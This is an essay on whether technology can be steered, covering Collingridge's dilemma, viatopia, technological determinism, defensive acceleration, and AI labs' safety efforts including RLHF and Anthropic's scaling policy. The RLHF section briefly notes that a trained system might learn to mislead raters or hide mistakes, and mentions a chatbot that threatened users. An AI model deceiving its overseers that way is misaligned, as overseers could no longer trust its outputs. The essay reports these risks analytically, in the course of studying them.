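New technology makes it harder to correct errors as they appear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a fairly typical case. Companies began selling it in 1923. Some doctors warned that it was dangerous, but there was little evidence about how small amounts of lead in the air affected people. Good evidence of harm to children accumulated in the 1970s, when refineries and engines worldwide relied on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

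Some invented numbers show how the two problems interact. Suppose people learn about a technology's effects at a steady rate and know all of them after 20 years, while the share of the technology that they can still change falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over the same period. If the chance of a successful correction in year t is the product of the two, it is

(t/20)(1 − t/20),

which is highest in year 10, at only 25 per cent. If people learned twice as fast, the best chance would be 50 per cent. It would also be 50 per cent if they learned at the original rate but the technology took 40 years to become fixed.

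Collingridge put most of his hope in correcting errors as they appear, because he doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough. He wanted people to prefer technologies and decisions they could easily reverse, and to keep watching for mistakes. This reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to judge in advance which choices will be easy to reverse.

### Aiming for a good position

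Some longtermists have applied the same idea to the whole of civilisation. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may cool and set (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). If that is right, correction won't always be possible, so people have a reason to get into a good position to choose while society can still change, even if they don't know what future they want.

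*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) develops this into the idea of viatopia, which the collected *Better Futures* series also mentions. MacAskill compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to, wherever they are going, because they can see the land from there. More exactly, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He estimates that the present world's expected value is 5 to 10 per cent of that outcome's.

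MacAskill contrasts his own approach with two others. Utopians decide what the ideal society looks like and aim for it, but many past utopias look horrible to later generations. The other is Popper's piecemeal reform, or what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopia", a future of small, steady improvements. MacAskill sees a lot of good in it but thinks it won't be enough if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Many huge problems would then arrive together, and people would have to decide which to address first. For example, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down until they are better at cooperating. Somebody who only fixes the most urgent problem might choose the cures and damage the long-term future.

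MacAskill also compares piecemeal reform to "hill-climbing", in which a walker keeps taking small steps uphill. A walker in fog can reach the top of a hill this way, but the hill may be a low one, and reaching a higher one would mean going down first.

His provisional list of what a viatopia might need begins with things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It continues with conditions that would help people choose well:

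- A wide variety of futures should remain possible.
- People should be able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments should tend to win public debates.
- Decisions should help people achieve what they value.
- These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

The long reflection, an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord, is one possible viatopia. Humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what the best society would be before trying to create it. MacAskill no longer assumes the reflection would have to be long, since AI might do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

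### A basin of good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt's essay *Beyond Maxipok* explains why aiming at such a position might work even though people can't see far ahead. It distinguishes the planning horizon, which is how far ahead people can prepare for specific events, from the foresight horizon, beyond which they usually can't predict anything about the effects of their actions. The planning horizon is usually less than twenty years away, while the foresight horizon is perhaps a thousand years away or much less.

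Extinction is one exception to the second limit. It is a "basin of attraction", a condition that a civilisation doesn't leave once it has entered it. People can therefore predict something about the very distant future by judging whether humanity will die out before the foresight horizon. Bostrom's "Maxipok" test of existential risk is based on this reasoning.

Cotton-Barratt thinks there is also a good basin. He argues that a great future requires many correct decisions and that nobody is likely to make them all by chance. With twenty such decisions, each with an even chance of going right, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in a million. A process that got each one right 98 per cent of the time would get all twenty right about 67 per cent of the time. Such a process would also favour successors that decided at least as well as it did, so it would tend to protect and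 improve itself. Cotton-Barratt calls the region from which this would happen the basin of good reflective governance. The reflection needn't happen in a separate period, and might continue forever as new questions came up.

He doesn't think anyone should try to set up good reflective governance within the next twenty years, because nobody knows what it requires. Thoughtful dictators who had missed something important, or AI systems that reflected carefully on how to make as many paperclips as possible, would also stay in power and preserve their aims. He worries more about leaving out an essential value than about including an unnecessary one, since a good process could later discard what it didn't need. For now he favours general improvements in honesty, cooperation and truth-seeking, and research into what such governance would involve.

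### Whether this avoids the need for foresight

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The travellers suggest part of an answer, since they can know that higher ground will help them reach most destinations without knowing where they should go. Avoiding nuclear war seems to help in the same way. This is less clear for wealth and technology, which are useful for almost any purpose, including conquest and repression, so a society with bad aims may do more harm if it is rich.

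The exact definition also requires the long-range forecasting that correction was supposed to avoid, because judging whether a society is a viatopia means estimating the expected value of its whole future. A society with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of the best feasible future would qualify, although it lacks the very low risk of catastrophe on MacAskill's list. In practice, people would have to use the list instead and rely on a separate argument that the things on it lead to good futures.

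Another commenter, Simon, asked when viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both want peace, knowledge and prosperity. The choice between faster cures and slower AI is one case. Simon also suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and rules against monopoly, might be the best route to viatopia, because markets adjust without anybody choosing the result. Ord objected that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. One person could have everything while billions lived in misery, and a perfect market would not correct this. Simon agreed that his approach would have to rely heavily on redistribution.

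Keeping options open is also an intervention, and it has side effects. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests several ways to do it and warns that many of them may be mistaken or harmful. For example, giving one country a large lead in AI could let it slow down at the most dangerous point without being overtaken. But the lead would also concentrate power in that country, which could lead to the kind of lock-in the plan was meant to prevent. Similarly, a body strong enough to keep humanity safe during a long reflection might also be able to decide who took part in it. Complex cluelessness therefore applies to these plans too.

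Temporary commitments look more promising. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, and Forethought proposes similar clauses for new global institutions, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network, is an encouraging precedent. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States. But good laws would expire too. If a law faced a renewal vote every 20 years and had a 90 per cent chance of winning each one, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving a century. By comparison, just under 80 per cent of Freitas-Groff's narrow winners were still in force after that long.

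The process of reflection could also be flawed. Forethought argues that it is still easier to get close enough to a good process than to the right moral view, because people who reason about morality in a slightly wrong way may discover their mistake, whereas people with a slightly wrong moral view will probably try to preserve it. This is plausible for small flaws, but it depends on how often reflection introduces new errors. Suppose that in each generation a society has a 10 per cent chance of correcting a wrong answer to a given moral question and a 2 per cent chance of abandoning a right one. In the long run it would have the right answer 10/12, or about 83 per cent, of the time. If a great future depended on five such questions with independent answers, the society would have all five right about 40 per cent of the time.

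That calculation assumes that reflection usually moves people towards the truth. Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, doubts that it does. People disagree strongly about which arguments are good, so they may not agree on whether a debate has gone well. Many also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and are unlikely to admit it. Wei Dai thinks solving these problems would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Cotton-Barratt is more hopeful because he mostly expects good ways of reflecting to lead to similar conclusions, but he offers this as an intuition rather than an argument.

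Two aims on MacAskill's list also conflict. One is to keep many futures possible, and the other is to make the arrangements for choosing among them hard to overturn. Whatever protects those arrangements from a would-be dictator also makes any mistake in them harder to correct, including a mistake about whose arguments count.

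## Whether the direction of technology can be chosen

Most plans for steering a civilisation depend on which technologies people have and when they get them. Technological determinism is the view that people have very little choice about which technologies arise, when they arise, or how they affect society. If determinists are right, a civilisation will reach a good future only if its technology happens to lead there.

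### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version of this view. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where people can put barriers in the way but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

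The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Its launch announcement, which *You Better Mechanize* quotes, describes the company's products as simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data for AI. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, the company's website gives the size of its market as the total of the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. The essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Its argument is convenient for people who sell automation and need engineers, though that doesn't make it wrong.

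People have sometimes made the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium, without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. At least six men claimed to have had the idea of the electric railway independently. The futurist Kevin Kelly (2010) discusses such cases in *Convergence* and suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in a very similar sequence.

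Societies with no contact also develop in similar ways. When Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies tend to find it.

Finally, they argue that those who refuse a valuable technology give up too much. Countries can do without nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons, and states kept building them despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed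 within five years. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

The narrower claim is now that people can't prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they may be able to delay it or regulate its use. This is easier to defend than the comparison to a stream, and it leaves a lot of room for deliberate choice, since a delay or a regulation can matter a great deal.

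The evidence from simultaneous invention is also weaker than it looks. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds each year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, so the average wait is about 1.5 years. Removing one team adds only about five weeks. But if all ten depend on the same funding and it ends, the invention may not come at all. Hall and Héroult had read much of the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of industry. The fact that both succeeded shows that neither man was necessary, but it is little evidence about whether the shared chemistry and the expected market were necessary.

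### Free choices under competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a more careful account in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe accepts the old objection to determinism, that technology only opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition then forces people through it. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others will eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

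Institutions, like machines, spread in this way. American warships forced Japan to open itself to trade in the 1850s. Japan's leaders overthrew the old order in 1868 and built railways, factories, a conscript army and a modern tax system within a generation. They chose to do this, but their main alternative was to be at the mercy of countries that already had these things.

How much freedom competition leaves depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose countries that adopt a technology begin with 5 per cent of the world economy, and no country ever changes its mind. If the adopters' economies grow faster than the others' by a proportion g each year, the ratio between the two groups starts at 1/19 and is multiplied by 1 + g every year. The adopters have half the world economy when

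(1 + g)ᵗ = 19.

That takes about 31 years with an advantage of 10 per cent a year, about 149 years at 2 per cent, and nearly 1,500 years at 0.2 per cent. A country that refuses a technology offering only a 0.2 per cent advantage has many generations to reconsider, or to persuade its rivals to refuse it too.

Dafoe also explains why scholars have disagreed so sharply. They study technology at different scales, and each side can be right at its own. Historians who study one invention closely find rival designs, dead ends and people who had no idea what they were creating. Nothing in the bicycle's early history, for example, seems to have required its present shape. Researchers who look at centuries find steady trends, such as faster transport and stronger materials, that don't seem to depend on any one person's decisions.

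The pressure to adopt technology also varies over time. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how states adopted technology over the past two hundred years, links the speed of adoption to the level of competition between them. That supports Dafoe's mechanism. But if competition is what forces societies to adopt a technology, then a treaty or an alliance that reduces competition gives them more choice about whether to adopt it.

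### Unused wheels and late hourglasses

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, is the most detailed reply to the Mechanize essay. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, an AI company developing models that serve individual users, and he wants engineers to work on that kind of AI instead. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes their order, since people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows.

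Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but he notes that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas and loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. *No True Scotland* gives the example of Cahokia, a dominant and complex society in North America that had no writing.

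Some inventions also arrived very late. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to map more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them. Glass-blowing began about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. People apparently had the main technique they needed for about thirteen centuries before they made one.

These cases count against the claim that invention follows quickly once it is possible. They count less against the argument from competition, because a technology like the hourglass doesn't decide wars. The Aztecs are an example of what Dafoe describes, since they lost their empire to invaders with steel, ships and horses, though Old World diseases and the invaders' local allies were also major causes. Drago complains that determinists can always answer that a missing technology will turn up later, or that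 it can't have been very useful if people rejected it. This is a fair complaint against anyone who judges a technology's usefulness only after seeing whether people adopted it. But a determinist who named the irresistible technologies in advance could be proved wrong.

Small groups may also affect timing. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit with a pledge of a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and that Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models rather than keep it secret. He thinks decisions like these brought advanced AI forward by decades. That is hard to check, because nobody knows who else would have done the same work. His view that small groups can affect how a technology is used once it exists is better supported. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His superiors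 might not have launched a nuclear attack if he had told them it was real, but very few people were in a position to affect that decision.

Drago asks why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if the outcome is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues' answer is that people can still hasten it. But then they have to accept that choices affect when a technology arrives, and someone who can bring it forward by five years can presumably also help to delay it.

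*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, explains why the way a change happens matters even if the change is inevitable. The British Empire was probably bound to end. The American colonies fought a war for independence, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The four countries are very different places partly because of how they became independent.

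### Four technologies people tried to restrain or promote

The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear reactor to a public grid in 1954. France decided in 1974 to rely on nuclear power, which grew from under a tenth of the country's electricity to about three-quarters within about fifteen years. Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The plant never opened, and Austria has never produced nuclear electricity commercially. US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, but the United States still produces more nuclear electricity than any other country.

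Nuclear power is the clearest evidence that countries can use the same technology very differently. Barnett and colleagues can reply that coal, gas and rivers made it easy to refuse, and they are right that Austria gave up very little. But the choice still had consequences, and people can use their control over a technology badly. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and during the phase-out it burned more coal than it would have if it had kept them all running.

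In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned monkeys by a similar method, and other scientists had already cloned human embryos for research. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child.

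Restraint on human cloning has worked so far, but it has been fairly easy because cloning is unreliable, most parents don't want it, and armies and companies have nothing to gain from it soon. A related case shows how fragile such restraint can be. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A court sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others, but only after the twins had been born.

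Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Only two airlines bought Concorde. It burned at least as much fuel as a jumbo jet to take about 100 people across the Atlantic, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

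Governments paid to bring supersonic airliners into service long before there was a commercial reason for them. Economics then mostly decided their fate, as a technological determinist would argue, but the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land had also removed many of the routes on which they might have made money. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar electricity remained far too expensive for most uses for decades. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese factories expanded enormously to meet the demand. The price of a panel fell from over $100 per watt in 1976 to less than 40 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

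Subsidies could make solar power competitive sooner because solar panels get cheaper as people make more of them. The price has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total ever produced has doubled. At that rate, a technology that has to become ten times cheaper before it can compete needs about 10.3 doublings (0.8¹⁰·³ ≈ 0.1). That takes about 41 years if the total doubles every four years, but about 21 if subsidies make it double every two.

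Drago treats renewable energy as his best example of steering. He says it now accounts for close to half of electricity production, but worldwide it produces about a third, and his figure is nearer its share of generating capacity. His main point still holds. Barnett and colleagues think people can give up a technology only if it has a good substitute, and solar power shows that people can sometimes create the substitute on purpose. Solar panels would probably have become cheap eventually without subsidies, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime would have warmed the climate for centuries.

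| Technology | Did choice change what people invented? | When they got it? | How they used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, very differently from one country to another |
| Human cloning | Perhaps, as no cloned child is known | Yes, so far | Yes, scientists clone animals and embryos |
| Supersonic airliners | No | Yes, earlier | Yes, mostly over oceans |
| Solar power | No | Yes, cheap panels came earlier | Yes, subsidies decided where it first spread |

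None of the four gave its adopters a quick, overwhelming advantage, so they don't refute the narrower determinist claim. Barnett and colleagues' preferred test is nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. States couldn't agree to do without these weapons altogether. But choices, along with American security guarantees and some luck, seem to have greatly affected who has them and whether anyone uses them.

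Drago hopes that people can repeat the success of solar power by developing AI that assists workers so well that employers don't want to replace them. But solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant, so buyers switch once the panels are cheaper, whereas work done with an AI assistant always includes the cost of the person's time. If the person earns $20 an hour and an autonomous system does the same job for $5, even a free assistant won't close the gap. The person would have to add at least $15 an hour of value that the system couldn't. Drago thinks people's local knowledge and judgement could be worth that much, which may be true in some jobs and for some time.

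### Getting the defence first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without trying to stop technology as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. He thinks that if science continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible, so he largely agrees with the determinists about which technologies will eventually exist. His proposal relies only on changing the order in which they arrive.

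Suppose that cheap tools for making a pandemic virus will arrive in 20 years, and that a reliable defence, such as very fast vaccines and filters that clean indoor air, will arrive in 30. While the tools exist without the defence, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year. Over the ten-year gap that comes to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If funders bring the defence forward by ten years, they close the gap and remove the 18 per cent risk of catastrophe. Either way, the world has the same two technologies in year 30, unless the catastrophe has already happened.

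Nobody knows the dates in practice. Let λ be the yearly rate at which the threat arrives, δ the rate at which the defence arrives, and h the rate of catastrophe while the threat exists without the defence. If all three are constant, the chance of a catastrophe is

P = λ/(λ + δ) × h/(h + δ).

The first fraction is the chance that the threat comes first, and the second is the chance that a catastrophe then happens before the defence arrives. The table starts with λ and δ both at 0.05 a year, so each technology takes 20 years on average to arrive. Both are certain to arrive eventually.

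| Change | Slow danger (h = 0.02) | Fast danger (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% |
| Threat develops half as fast | 10% | 30% |
| Defence develops twice as fast | 6% | 28% |
| Both develop twice as fast | 8% | 42% |
| Defence twice as fast, threat four times as fast | 11% | 56% |

Speeding up a defence helps more than slowing the threat by the same factor, because it also shortens any period when the threat has arrived and the defence has not. It is also usually easier politically, because slowing a dangerous technology normally requires many governments to agree.

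In 1974 a small group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safety rules, and most of the work then resumed in suitable laboratories. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than some biologists had feared, so it is hard to say that the pause prevented a disaster. But it did put precautions in place before the research spread, which shows that scientists can sometimes hold back research until precautions are ready if few laboratories can do the work.

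### Knowing which technologies protect

The calculation assumes that people can tell a defence from a threat, but the same research often helps with both. Studying how a virus spreads between people can lead to a better vaccine or a worse weapon, and a program that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. The last row of the table represents research that doubles the speed of the defence and quadruples the speed of the threat. This research is still worth doing if the danger is slow, because ending the gap matters most, but it makes a catastrophe more likely if the danger is fast. People therefore need to know how quickly others would misuse a technology, as well as whether they could.

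People trying to favour protective technologies also have to classify a technology early, while it is still easy to influence but its effects are hardest to predict. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Even a defensive technology can increase danger. A country with a reliable missile defence could attack its enemies without fearing retaliation, so building one may frighten them into acting first. The United States and the Soviet Union took this risk seriously enough to sign a treaty in 1972 that strictly limited missile defences.

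By then, the United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union later did the same. The defences had helped to increase the threat they were meant to counter. A virus can't anticipate a vaccine programme, though someone planning an attack might choose a different virus in response to one. Differential development is therefore likely to work better against accidents and natural hazards than against a capable opponent who can observe and respond to it.

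Finally, a protective technology might arrive just as soon without any help. Companies already have good reasons to sell security software, so another million dollars of funding may change little. The best opportunities are probably defences that benefit everyone and nobody can easily charge for, like early warning of a new disease.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a recent version of the idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to build faster but favour technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include air filtering, vaccines, secure software, and tools that help the public spot false claims.

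Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom on who controls the defence. A world government could protect people from pandemics by watching every laboratory, but it could also use that power to oppress them. Clean air protects everyone in a room without anyone deciding who deserves protection. Buterin thinks societies that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to be freer and more peaceful, but this evidence is only suggestive because Afghanistan is also mountainous.

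In a 2025 follow-up essay, he accepted that defensive technology might not be ready in time if people soon build superintelligent AI. He suggested making the users and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would consider using controls on specialised chips to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would give defences time to develop, but whoever operated the controls would hold the kind of central power that d/acc was supposed to avoid.

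Making defence easier also helps people with bad aims. Strong encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents, and a dictatorship that nobody can attack may last much longer than one that fears its neighbours. In Assadi's account, an advantage for defence could free communities from competition. It could also make early claims to territory permanent, so whether people settle who owns what before or after they develop defences could matter as much as whether they develop defences before or after weapons.

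## What attempts to steer AI have produced

People who worry about advanced AI have spent more than ten years trying to influence how it develops. Each effort raises three separate questions: whether it changed what anyone did, whether it changed the risk, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. For example, a company might adopt a strict safety policy that doesn't affect the risk, or one that reduces the risk but that a regulator would have required a year later.

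### Laboratories founded out of worry

In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

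In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and some colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in the most advanced systems, so studying them requires an organisation that can build such systems and puts safety first. Dario Amodei has also said he wants a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to match them.

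Both plans start from the determinist idea that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone does, so a careful builder is better than a careless one. But an extra competitor could make everyone hurry.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who feared superintelligent AI inspired others to build it by spreading the belief that it was possible and enormously powerful. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by an institute that warned about AI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject, and months later helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky, who compared the world to a ship, joined its board. Leaders of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can, also encouraged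 talented people to work at these laboratories.

Landau-Taylor thinks the people warning about AI should have foreseen that they would start an arms race. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in the movement why their warnings wouldn't do so. By his account, both knew the argument and agreed it was plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of the warnings would outweigh this risk. He admits he expected a contest between governments, not between American companies seeking profit.

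Landau-Taylor's account of who funded, founded and staffed the laboratories is good evidence that people worried about AI changed what happened. It is weaker evidence that AI would have arrived much later without them, since Google had bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and he doesn't estimate how much later. A commenter on the website LessWrong said he knows the movement well and described him as a longtime member of its wider community. That makes his story of 2013 more credible, though it still depends on his memory of private conversations.

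There is also some evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would do the same. But the British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, so some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic.

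The history of Claude is evidence that deliberate effort does not reliably steer AI. Anthropic had trained an early version by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint delayed its own product by some months, but OpenAI's release set the pace for the industry.

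A laboratory can therefore raise standards and intensify competition at the same time. Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that without the new laboratory, whoever builds the first very powerful system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The new laboratory has a 25 per cent chance of getting there first, and if it does, its chance of causing a disaster is only 10 per cent. If r is the risk when somebody else gets there first, the total risk is

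0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × r.

If the other companies copy its safeguards and r falls to 18 per cent, the total falls to 16 per cent. If the extra competition makes them hurry and r rises above 23.3 per cent, the total is higher than it would have been without the new laboratory. A laboratory twice as careful as its competitors can therefore do harm overall by making them slightly less careful. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the evidence shows that the founders changed the industry but not whether they made it safer.

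### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research. Engineers can't write down a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. The method uses those judgements in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second system, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
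3. Further training adjusts the first system so that it produces answers with high scores.

A common version assumes that if the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e⁻⁽ʳ¹⁻ʳ²⁾).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with human feedback to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT came out later that year and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

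Christiano defends work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never expected RLHF to solve the whole problem, because people can't always judge an answer correctly and a capable system might learn to mislead them. But he thinks researchers have to try the basic solution before they can study how it fails, and many of the more ambitious proposals use the same parts. He also thinks that deliberately keeping AI less useful would only have led to faster progress later.

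A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had succeeded because of RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in investment was reasonable, and guessed that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought this delay was too low, partly because money attracted by ChatGPT was more likely to fund work on AGI, and so might count three to five times as much as other AI investment.

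They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought that training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect. A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes insulted and threatened people. The critic took this as evidence against Christiano, because Microsoft seemed to have used the next best alternative to RLHF and got a product nobody could sell. But the critic was an outsider guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

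Another commenter noted a problem with the defence that "somebody would have done it anyway". If other companies would soon have developed RLHF to make money, the early work did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, can still matter a great deal. This is right, and it means that the benefits and harms both depend on how much earlier RLHF arrived. If safety researchers had it two years earlier than they otherwise would have, they gained two years of studying its faults, and companies gained up to two years of selling better products. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

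Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) clearly changed what AI companies did. Its effect on risk is harder to judge, even leaving aside any effect on the pace of AI development, because the training rewards answers that look good to people. It removes many harmful answers, but it can also reward a system for hiding a mistake well.

### Safer systems that fail later

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, argues more generally that safety work can backfire. It compares AI to a climber who will eventually fall. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, so the fall does more damage. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail, and does more harm the more powerful it is when it fails, then safety measures that only postpone the failure make it worse.

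Suppose the harm from a failure doubles with each year of progress. A safety measure that delays the failure by two years makes it four times as harmful. But if the measure also has a chance q of preventing the failure altogether, the expected harm changes from 1 to

4(1 − q),

so the measure does good on average if q is above 75 per cent. The threshold is lower if the two years give people time to prepare, and higher if harm grows faster.

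The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. It also treats failure as one event, but engineers can often prevent a larger failure by investigating a small one. Small failures became common enough in 2026 to give some idea of how companies respond to them.

### A promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It meant the promise to hold even when competition made stopping hard, and to give other companies and governments a rule to copy.

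Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had some effect on the company's behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. As the policy required, it added filters against such requests and tightened the model's security.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this exception is that if a careful company stops and its competitors carry on, less careful companies will build the most advanced systems, and the careful one will lose its influence over what they do.

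But if every company made the same exception and paused only when it had a significant lead, the rule would fail when people most needed it. In a close race no company would have such a lead, so none would pause, though all of them might prefer a pause that everyone joined. A promise to stop if the others stop could avoid this, provided each company could check what the others were doing. Anthropic's original promise was easy to understand because it didn't depend on what competitors did, but that also made it hard to keep.

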